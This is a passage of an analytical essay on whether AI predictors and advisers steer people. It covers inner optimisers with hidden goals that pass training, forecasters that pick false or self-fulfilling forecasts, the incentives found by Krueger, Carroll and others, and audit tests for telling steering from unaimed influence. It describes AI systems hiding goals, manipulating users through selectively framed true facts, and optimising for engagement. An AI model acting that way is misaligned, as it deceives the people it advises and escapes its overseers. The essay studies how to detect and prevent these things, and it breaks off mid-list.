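A network that learns to predict well may contain a process that searches for good answers, which researchers call an inner optimiser. This process might have a goal of its own. If its goal were to increase the number of engineers, but it gave accurate answers throughout training, its loss would be as low as an honest predictor's, so training would not select against it.

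Selection-based accounts handle this case badly if they count only training as selection. Training never favoured the network's answers for producing engineers, so these accounts would class the network with the accurate adviser. Yet once the network started choosing its answers to produce more engineers, it would plainly be steering. Wright's own formula gives the right verdict if "because" can refer to the system's present reasoning as well as its past training, since the answer would then occur because of what it tends to do. But an auditor couldn't tell from a description of the training that the network was choosing its answers this way.

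Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound holds whether the errors come from a hidden goal or from ordinary mistakes. In either case, causing the harm takes a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to questions about danger, and they argue that this pattern is rare at every level of accuracy. The predictor also has to support its conclusions with explicit statements, and training checks the probabilities of these statements against one another, so a goal that the system can put into words should appear among them. They concede that the system might have internal states that it can't put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

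The reply is strongest against a goal that appears by chance. Networks that can plan are also extremely rare at random initialisation, but training finds them when planning improves predictions. If the features that make a network good at prediction also made a hidden goal more likely, the reply would be weaker, because C_bad could be very large even though no signal ever rewarded the goal. Bengio and colleagues recognise that training can favour dangerous predictors through such accidental correlations. They suggest testing whether anything the training process responds to, such as the size of its corrections, distinguishes dangerous predictors from others with the same loss.

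They also treat it as a recognisable statistical sign of intention when a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. This sign is informative only if the outcome requires different answers in different circumstances, as manipulating 2% of users and sparing the rest did. Of the four advisers, the skewed one reliably produces extra engineers without aiming to, because repeating one word is enough.

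### Selection outside the training run

Developers can follow the rule during training and still select for consequences afterwards. Suppose they train ten predictors, try all of them on the public, and keep the one that brings in the most revenue. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude this by requiring that the choice among saved versions depend only on measurements from the fixed dataset.

Breaking this rule once would increase the risk at most tenfold, because the chosen predictor can be dangerous only if at least one of the ten is. But if developers make ten variants of each winner and choose again, the limit rises tenfold with every round, and after nine rounds it is a billion times the original risk. Evolution builds elaborate traits from random mutations through the same kind of repeated selection. A bound on the risk from a single training run is therefore little reassurance if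 users' preferences guide a long series of runs.

The rules do allow the consequences of predictions to enter later datasets. After a predictor advises a year's students, records of their careers may become training data for the next run. Bengio and colleagues argue that no predictor gains from manipulating this future data, because its own training uses only data that already exist. This answers the worry that training rewards manipulation, but feedback between runs is still possible. A predictor's errors can change what students do, and the next predictor then learns from the result.

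Market selection is the hardest kind to exclude. Customers may prefer a rival system that learned from user reactions, and the more careful developer may go out of business. Bengio and colleagues address the related fear that a system without goals couldn't compete. They propose putting any necessary agency into separate software with explicit, audited rules, which could search databases or run programs while the predictor remained disinterested. This might make the product more useful, but customers could still prefer a rival system that flatters them.

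## Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A student might ask the accurate adviser how likely she is to become an engineer, instead of which career suits her. A high figure may encourage her and a low one may put her off, so any answer the adviser gives affects which answer is right. This is the hardest case for the distinction between influence and steering. The adviser's only objective is accuracy, but if several answers would each turn out to be right, the one it gives will help to decide her career.

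### When hearing the forecast changes the event

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of the event it forecasts. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being spoken. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges him a higher interest rate, which can cause him to default. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps him at home.

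A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct once people have heard it. In symbols, a probability p is self-consistent when

p = P(event | do(announce p)).

Suppose that telling the student she has probability p of becoming an engineer makes her true chance 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.8 makes the chance 0.6, and announcing 0.6 makes it 0.5, so both forecasts are wrong. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, the only forecast that is accurate once she has heard it. An adviser whose forecast must be accurate at that point therefore has to announce 0.4.

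Some questions have no self-consistent answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. If distancing always prevents the cases, and its absence always leads to them, then every forecast is wrong, because a forecast above one half prevents the cases and any other forecast lets them happen.

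Some questions have more than one answer that would come true if announced. In the preprint *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much funding the start-up gets. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the true probability will match it. However, 0.8 is unstable. After an announcement slightly below 0.8, the true probability is lower than the announced one, so an oracle that kept revising its answer would end up at 0.1.

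All three answers are accurate, so the oracle can't use accuracy to choose between them, and its choice decides whether the company will probably fail or probably succeed. Heitzig worries that a capable system could skew this choice towards outcomes it happens to favour. LawZero's example of the number that moves up or down has the same problem on a larger scale, because any of a whole range of forecasts would come true if the system made it.

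### How a forecaster gains from a predictable world

Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, it may not be the one that scores best. Suppose the adviser's penalty is the squared gap between its forecast and the result, which is 1 if the student becomes an engineer and 0 if she doesn't. If her true chance is t, the expected penalty for announcing p is

(p − t)² + t(1 − t).

The first term is the adviser's error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is exactly right. If the forecast can't affect t, the adviser does best by announcing t, which is why forecasters use this penalty.

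But here t = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1p. The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24, all from uncertainty. Announcing 0 lowers the student's chance to 0.2 and the expected penalty to 0.20, with 0.04 from error and 0.16 from uncertainty. The adviser therefore scores best with a false forecast that halves the number of engineers, because students who rarely become engineers are easier to predict. With a logarithmic penalty, which is much higher for confident mistakes, the adviser scores best by announcing about 0.18, which is still false.

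Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that forecasts which maximise the expected score generally don't match what the forecaster believes. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design a scoring rule whose best forecast is as close as they like to a self-consistent one. They also prove that no scoring rule can do this for more than two outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the distortion as usually being towards more extreme outcomes.

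An adviser that chose its forecasts by this calculation would be steering. It would aim to make students predictable, and would discourage them from engineering only as a means to that. An auditor could detect this by comparing forecasts with results, since one in five of the students who heard "0" would become engineers. The same comparison wouldn't expose an oracle that always picked the highest self-consistent figure because it favoured start-ups, since all of its forecasts would come true. The squared penalty doesn't settle the founder's case either. When each forecast equals the true probability, the expected penalty is 0.09 for announcing 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9, so 0.1 (probable failure) and 0.9 (probable success) are tied.

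### Whether training finds the incentive

Training on fixed records doesn't reward a forecaster for making the world predictable, but *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests several ways this behaviour could still arise. A system might search possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data and then generalise badly once it can influence events. Or its developers might use a method other than gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error.

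In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested that last possibility in very simple worlds. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers at every step. Both numbers averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But whenever the program predicted more than 0.5 for the first number, the second was exactly zero on the next step. The program could therefore make a later prediction easier by accepting a larger error now.

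Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the high prediction despite the same penalty, because the copying step favoured programs that had made their own future easier.

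In another test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 immediately and raised it by 1 on the next step, but the training was supposed to count only the immediate reward. Population-based training again led many programs to cooperate. Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, also led to cooperation, without any copying between programs. In three of five runs, the program cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to receive the reward for cooperating on a step when it was cooperating again. A system can therefore pick up such an incentive without selection between versions, though a forecaster that learns from a fixed dataset wouldn't generate this kind of record of actions and rewards.

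The researchers also simulated a news recommender that tried to predict which articles readers would click. They built the simulation so that showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the selection used the service less. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker programs couldn't find the strategy of changing readers' interests.

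Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs through different copies of the world, so that no program benefited from the results of its own actions. This brought the behaviour close to its normal level in the two simple tests but didn't work for the recommender.

These experiments show that the incentive can take effect without any change to the stated objective, but the programs were tiny, so the results don't show how often this happens in large systems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues later found manipulation in language models, but they rewarded the models for users' approval, so their experiments don't show whether training for accuracy alone would have the same result.

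### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

One way to remove the incentive is to reward only the forecasts that nobody sees. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the event and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the forecast was.
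3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by forecasting what will happen if the answer goes unread. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. What happens in the world with readers doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

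Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. They set each company's profit after a published forecast at 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing the forecast of 6 still raised the profit by 1.8, so the network had considerable influence on profits, but the design gave it no incentive to steer them.

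The design also has practical drawbacks. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the process can score a hidden answer only if somebody tests the treatment anyway. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model the system uses for planning.

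Heitzig objects that the unread forecast assumes nobody reads it, which is false by the time the founder has it. She knew when she asked the question that she would read the answer. In his worked version of the example, her chance is 0.4 if she hears nothing, but it falls to about 0.31 if the oracle announces 0.4.

This objection is about usefulness more than safety. A founder who understands that 0.4 is only a baseline hasn't been misled, though she doesn't know her chances. People who want a warning often want the unread forecast. Someone who asks what could go wrong with a bridge wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes to make the forecast false.

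### Asking about every possible answer

Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero propose another kind of hypothetical question. During training, they would ask the system how probable an event would be if the system were to output q, for different values of q. Because the question supplies q, the system doesn't choose what to announce. In the student's case, correct answers would follow the line 0.2 + 0.5q, from which anyone could work out that 0.4 is self-consistent.

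Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem. Records show what happened after the forecasts that people heard, but not what would have happened if they had heard different ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect events, and adding the results to the training data.

The forecaster could instead make the forecast conditional on how people respond to it. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could say there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever the officials decide. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through that decision. For the start-up, the forecaster would have to specify everything the forecast might change, including the investment and how hard the founder works.

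Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can still reward false conditional forecasts, because only one of the conditions comes about. If officials impose distancing, for example, nobody can check an exaggerated forecast of what would have happened without it. The researchers propose two remedies, one of which ties the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out for whoever makes it. That may produce honest forecasts, but it also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which LawZero wants to avoid.

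### Choosing by a written rule

In LawZero's design, once the replies for every q are available, the software around the predictor picks an answer for the founder. Bengio and colleagues require the software to choose among self-consistent answers by explicit criteria that people can audit. If no answer is self-consistent, the software may pick the one that comes closest.

The criteria may include safety, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If the harm is investors losing their savings, this might favour announcing 0.1, because less money would then go into the company, but if the harm is employees losing their jobs, it might favour 0.9. Either way, the software chooses the answer for its effect on the world, so the system as a whole is steering. Bengio and colleagues accept this steering because people can read the rule and object to it, whereas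 they might never discover a preference hidden inside the predictor.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the answer that commits least about the future. If this means the forecast closest to even odds, the oracle would announce 0.8 to the founder. A slight error in that figure could start the slide towards 0.1, so the rule can still have large consequences.

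### Answering with a set

Heitzig wants to stop the oracle from choosing its answer without removing its influence, since people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn. His oracle answers with a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

It isn't enough to require that the founder's chance after hearing the set lies somewhere within it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 would always pass, and so would 0.1 alone or 0.9 alone, which brings back the original choice. Heitzig's condition is stricter, because it allows for a founder who adopts only part of the set and acts on that. Write f(C′) for her chance of success if she acts on the set C′. The answer C must satisfy

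C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

This means that every probability in the set can result from some reading of the set, and no reading leads to a probability outside it. The empty set counts as one of the parts and stands for hearing nothing. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest set that meets the condition.

The founder's example shows how to build this set. Her chance is 0.4 if she hears nothing, so the set starts with 0.4. If she hears 0.4, her chance becomes 0.31, so 0.31 is added. Her chance becomes about 0.23 if she hears 0.31 alone and 0.27 if she hears both figures, so those are added too, and the process continues. The final set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. The process never reaches 0.8 or 0.9 because it starts below the threshold at 0.8 and moves down.

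Heitzig therefore offers a second rule, which gives the smallest such set that also contains every self-consistent figure. For the founder, this is everything from 0.10 to 0.90. His formula for her reaction supposes that she responds to the middle of the range, and that a wide range pulls her chance back towards 0.4. The possible answers then have these effects:

| How the oracle decides | What the founder hears | Her chance afterwards |
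|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as if nobody will read it | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Picks the lowest self-consistent figure | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Picks the highest self-consistent figure | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gives Heitzig's smallest set | 0.10 to about 0.26, and points up to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Gives the set with every self-consistent figure | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |

Heitzig also has a simpler version that always gives an interval. It requires, among other things, that the reaction to a range always fall within the span of reactions to the single figures in it. The interval then runs from the chance without a forecast to the self-consistent figure that repeated revision would reach. If the student's chance were 0.3 without a forecast, the oracle would answer "0.3 to 0.4". This is less precise than it could be, because 0.4 is the only single figure that comes true and the oracle has no others to choose from.

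The preprint supports all this with proofs and computed examples, not with tests on a trained system.

### Who picks the rule, and who narrows the set

Heitzig's rules leave the oracle nothing to decide, but someone has to choose which rule it follows. He calls this "a real modelling decision", and in his example the founder's chance of success is 22% or 41% depending on the choice. A designer who chose the smallest set because it discourages start-ups would be steering founders through the oracle. If the designer chose it because it is mathematically simpler, it would discourage founders just as much, but unintentionally.

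Fixing the rule in advance does prevent the designer from adapting it to each founder and the oracle from switching rules to get a different result. The recruiting adviser needs that flexibility if students' reactions change.

The rule also depends on the predictor's estimates. In the interval version, with the same reactions to single figures, the oracle answers "0.10 to 0.79" if the founder's chance without a forecast is 0.79, and "0.81 to 0.90" if it is 0.81. Overestimating this baseline by 0.02 could therefore turn a gloomy answer into a very encouraging one. Heitzig's rule prevents the oracle from choosing its answer directly, but a predictor with a hidden goal could still influence the answer through its estimates, so the predictor must already be disinterested.

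A reader who narrows the set reintroduces the choice. If the founder hears "0.10 to 0.90" and everyone involved proceeds as though the chance were 0.9, it will be 0.9. Heitzig allows for this, and there is a good case for leaving the decision to the founder, since it is her company. But his guarantee applies only when everyone acts on the same part of the set. If the founder believes 0.9 and her investors believe 0.1, it doesn't cover what will happen.

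A machine could also end up making the choice again. Many people would rather have a single number than a range, so a company might add a program that displays one figure from the set. If that program learned from users' ratings, it could start displaying the highest figure because founders like to see it. The founder would then be getting her answer from a system that chooses among forecasts, even though the oracle itself still doesn't.

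## Many accurate answers to one person over years

The founder asks her oracle one question, but a student who keeps using the accurate adviser after she graduates might ask it two a week for ten years, or about 1,000 questions about courses, jobs, cities and money. No single answer matters much, but together they could make her life very different from what it would otherwise have been. If she asked for every answer and every answer was true, it isn't obvious that anything has steered her.

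### How small effects add up

Suppose each answer moves some outcome, such as how technical her work becomes, by 0.01 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person and the average. A single word from the adviser has a far larger effect on her choice of career.

If the answers push in independent directions, most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of their number:

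0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3.

If they all push in the same direction, the total is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

A real life is unlikely to move as far as 10 standard deviations. A man that far above average height would be nearly two and a half metres tall. The calculation assumes that every effect lasts forever and that the student never resists. If each effect shrinks by 1% whenever she gets a new answer, the total levels off at 1 standard deviation when all the effects push in the same direction, and typically at about 0.07 when their directions are independent. Both totals will be smaller still if she grows tired of the advice.

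The answers don't all have to push the same way. If 55% push towards technical work and 45% push away from it, the expected total is 1 standard deviation if the effects don't fade. This lean would be hard to notice in the first 100 answers, because a fair coin gives at least 55 heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time. Over 1,000 answers, chance would produce a lean this large less than once in a thousand times.

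A large total in one direction is therefore strong evidence that the answers have a common cause. That cause may be an unaimed bias, like the skewed adviser's, or a fact about the student herself. If she has a gift for mathematics, accurate answers about her exams, courses and job offers will keep favouring technical work. An aim would produce the same total, so we can't tell from the total whether there was one.

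### How much people act on advice from chatbots

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a randomised trial to measure how often people follow a chatbot's advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

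Among people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. But the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

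These percentages don't measure causal influence as defined here, because the researchers didn't randomise which suggestion a person heard. Someone who already planned to exercise more could hear "exercise more" and truthfully report following the advice. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests existing plans don't fully explain the results, but that finding is only a correlation.

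The trial also relied on what people said they did. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) warns that people's opinions of an AI adviser are a poor guide to whether it changes their decisions. It cites radiologists who rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI but relied on it just as much. Luettgau and colleagues asked about actions rather than opinions, but a better test would record a decision before and after the advice. Their trial covered only one conversation with one model in one country, and an extra filter removed potentially harmful replies.

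Other systems may have a lasting benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app built to support well-being, in a randomised trial with students. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, such as those in which a user left a moral judgment or a personal decision to the AI. Claude models classified the conversations, and the researchers checked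 a sample against human ratings.

Roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice often don't tell the chatbot.

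A small risk per conversation can add up over years. If every conversation carried an independent 0.076% risk of severe potential for distorted beliefs, someone who had 1,000 conversations over ten years would have a 53% chance of at least one such conversation. In practice the risk is probably concentrated in fewer people, since Sharma and colleagues found higher rates among users who were vulnerable or strongly attached to the AI.

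Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in situations that reflect those beliefs. But privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, so they couldn't test this by following people over time. Their most common severe category mostly involved the AI agreeing with doubtful claims, which an accurate adviser wouldn't do. Their definition concerns what happens to the user, not why the system answered as it did, so a high rate wouldn't show that Claude was steering anyone.

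Of several longer studies from 2026, *Living with AI Companions* covers the most time. Researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, but only 439 completed the second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but they didn't assign anyone to use the service, so other changes in people's lives could explain the link. The study also looked at companionship, which is very different from accurate answers to practical questions.

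### The argument from requested answers

Suppose the evidence did show that an accurate adviser had changed a student's life. Someone could still argue that it hadn't steered her:

1. The student chose every question.
2. Every answer did no more than answer her question truthfully.
3. So each answer served only a target of hers.
4. If no single answer served any other target, the whole series didn't either.
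5. So the adviser didn't steer her, however much its answers changed her life.

The argument is plausible. A librarian who spends ten years fetching whatever books a reader asks for may change the reader's life, but few people would say the librarian steered her.

Premise 2 is most convincing for questions with a single right answer, such as what a course costs. But "What should I know about engineering?" has many true answers, and the adviser has to choose among them. Suppose there are ten relevant facts, five encouraging and five discouraging, and the adviser has room for three. It can choose them in 120 ways, 10 of which include only encouraging facts. An adviser that always chose one of those 10 would pass every fact-check without ever telling the student a discouraging fact. The wording can also push her one way, since "nine in ten graduates find work" sounds better than "one in ten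 graduates doesn't".

Sharma and colleagues found that people whose conversations showed potential for distorted actions often asked things like "what should I do" and "what do I say". Such questions leave the choice of answer almost entirely to the system. LawZero's predictor would have fewer answers to choose from, because it gives probabilities for specific statements, but any program that turned those probabilities into advice would have to choose which ones to mention.

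This freedom makes steering possible but doesn't show that it happened, since the skewed adviser might favour the encouraging facts too.

A student chooses her own questions, but the AI's earlier answers affect which ones she asks. If it tells her that engineering suits her, she'll probably ask which branch pays best, and she may never ask what nurses earn.

Earlier conversations also affect whom people want to ask. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner they had originally wanted.

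In a separate trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while it barely changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. The study recorded stated preferences, not whom people later turned to, but it suggests that a month of conversations can affect whom someone asks next.

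A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose a student's first question is equally likely to be about engineering or nursing. After that, the chance that she asks about each career is proportional to one plus the number of questions she has already asked about it. After 1,000 questions, every possible split is equally likely, and the chance that at least 90% of them are about the same career is about one in five. If she had chosen each topic by tossing a coin, the split would almost always be within five percentage points of even.

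The adviser in this model has no bias and no aim. Chance determines the person's early questions, which determine the rest. So premise 1 is true but supports the argument less than it seems to, because she might have asked quite different questions if the early answers had been different.

Under Premise 3, each answer serves a target of hers, but her targets may change over ten years. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. The assistant can serve only one of these goals, and doing so frustrates the other.

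The problem is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she was happy with fast food. She would then be truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

Serving a person's original goal doesn't always help them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but an assistant that helped him become one would make him miserable because he would hate the life. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of preferences the person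 could come to have. In some of their examples, only inaction passes this test.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence on preferences by comparing how someone's preferences develop with the system and how they would develop if it did nothing. By that measure, the accurate adviser may influence the student a great deal. If she learns that hospital nurses work many nights and decides she doesn't want to, the adviser has changed what she wants. But she would probably welcome a change that came from learning the truth, and the adviser isn't steering her if it told her only because she asked. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence only when every policy that is best for its objective changes how the person's preferences develop. An adviser whose objective is to give accurate facts about courses and salaries has no such incentive, though one that forecasts her behaviour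 might gain from making her predictable.

So the argument succeeds for an adviser that answers narrow questions and has no stake in what the student asks next or comes to want. For other advisers, premises 2 and 3 can be false even when everything the adviser says is true.

### Aim at the level of the whole history

Premise 4 fails for a different reason. A sailing boat can't head straight into the wind, so its crew reaches an upwind harbour by zigzagging, on a route that is aimed at the harbour even though no single leg points at it. An adviser could plan a series of answers in the same way. Each answer would then be aimed at the final outcome as one step towards it, but nobody could tell this from the answer alone.

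A series of answers can also be aimed at an outcome when the system plans nothing. Suppose a company tries two versions of an accurate adviser on different groups of students, and one version tends to mention salaries before working conditions. Each answer from this version moves a student towards engineering by 0.01 standard deviations more than an answer from the other. The company would need about 157,000 students in each group to detect the effect of one answer reliably. But if the effects fade as described above and add up to 1 standard deviation, it would need only about 16 in each group to detect the combined effect.

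If the company earns a fee for each engineer and keeps the version that produces more engineers, it has selected that version for the combined effect of years of answers. Nobody judged any single answer by its effect, and the company couldn't have detected one with a few dozen students. But the chosen version mentions salaries first because of what years of such answers do, and that is enough for steering on a selection-based account.

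Training can also reward a series of answers when the first one scores badly. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first one lowers the system's score by 100 points. But it also makes him enjoy them, so each later one adds 100 points. If the system's objective is to maximise the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step.

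True answers could work the same way. A student who hopes to be a nurse may dislike an answer about night shifts and rate it poorly. If that answer turns her towards engineering, and she then rates many answers about engineering highly, training that counts all her ratings may favour the answer about night shifts.

Developers could try to prevent this by rewarding the system only for the immediate result of each answer. That would protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can create other incentives. For example, a system trained this way favours clickbait because it gets a better immediate reaction. A system trained on longer-term results avoids clickbait because it later loses users' trust.

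### What memory adds

An adviser without memory answers each question as if it had never met the student. It can favor the same outcome every time, but it can't keep track of whether its earlier advice worked. Her questions may reveal some of this, though. If she asks which elective would suit a second-year nursing student, the adviser can tell that she didn't choose engineering.

An adviser that remembers a person can adjust to what she did last time. It is less clear whether memory also makes people more responsive to advice. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

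In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and became more inclined to take its advice. Neither kind of personalisation made the closeness grow faster. After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take advice than the group without personalisation. The group with questionnaire profiles narrowed this gap over the week, but the group whose chatbot had memory didn't reliably narrow it. Repeated use therefore seems to have mattered more than memory, at least over five days. This is compatible with the gain from personal information that Luettgau and colleagues found, since that gain was only about four percentage points and they measured it weeks after a single conversation.

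Memory may also give a system more personal information to use. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the memory group, although that group didn't report opening up more than the others. After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before, while people in the questionnaire group were still as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. That explanation is speculative, and the study had no control group without a chatbot.

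None of this shows that the chatbot with memory was steering anyone. Memory lets a system respond to the results of its advice, but to steer someone, the system also needs some reason to prefer one result to another.

Developers who tune an adviser to keep the student returning give it such a reason. The adviser then aims for her next visit, and her career matters only as far as it affects that. Every answer can still be true. The adviser might end each reply by mentioning another real difficulty she hadn't considered, or show so much sympathy that asking a friend seems unnecessary. In the 28-day trial, participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already liked confiding in the chatbot may have prompted more validation.

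### Evidence that would tell them apart

An adviser that steers towards an outcome should change its answers to compensate when events move away from that outcome. Suppose the student ignores the advice to become an engineer and enrols in nursing. A recruiting adviser with memory then has a reason to push harder for engineering or try a different argument. The accurate adviser may also change its answers, because her choice is evidence about what she likes and is good at, but its answers should move towards nursing rather than away from it.

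An auditor could test this without waiting for years. She would give the adviser two histories that differ only in whether the student followed its earlier advice, and ask the same open question after each, such as "What should I know before I decide?", so that the adviser can choose which facts to mention. She could also create a history in which a friend persuaded the student to become an engineer and the student has already qualified, and another in which the student is about to cancel her subscription.

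| Adviser | She ignored the advice to become an engineer | She is already an engineer | She is about to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Same answers, or a shift towards nursing | Answers fit her new situation | No change |
| Skewed | Same lean towards engineering | Same lean | No change |
| Recruiting, with memory | Pushes harder or tries another argument | Stops pushing | Pushes harder if she is still undecided |
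| Tuned to keep her returning | Says whatever is likely to keep her talking | Says whatever is likely to keep her talking | Gives her a reason to stay |

Compensation is evidence of steering, but not of harmful steering. The fit-seeking adviser would also try again if the student ignored advice that suited her. To tell a fit-seeking adviser from a recruiting one, the auditor would have to repeat the test with students suited to nursing and see which career the adviser keeps returning to.

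Comparing many students can also help tell these cases apart. In the model where early questions decide later ones, about half the students drift towards each career. A fixed bias moves all students in the same direction, including those who are already engineers. A recruiting adviser that compensates focuses on students it hasn't yet persuaded, so students who started with very different plans end up in the same career.

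If a lean towards engineering disappears when the auditor clears the adviser's memory, it depended on what the adviser knew about the student. If the lean remains, it could be the skewed adviser's accidental bias, or it could come from the company choosing the more profitable version. Neither makes the adviser compensate for anything, so no test of the answers will tell them apart. The auditor would need the company's records of which versions it compared and why it kept the one it did.

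## Which safety claims hold when influence is large but not aimed

Suppose the company hands over its records, and they show that it never chose a version of the adviser for its effect on students. Every other test also suggests that the adviser steers nobody. A million students use it. The argument for calling it safe has four steps:

1. The adviser only gives information.
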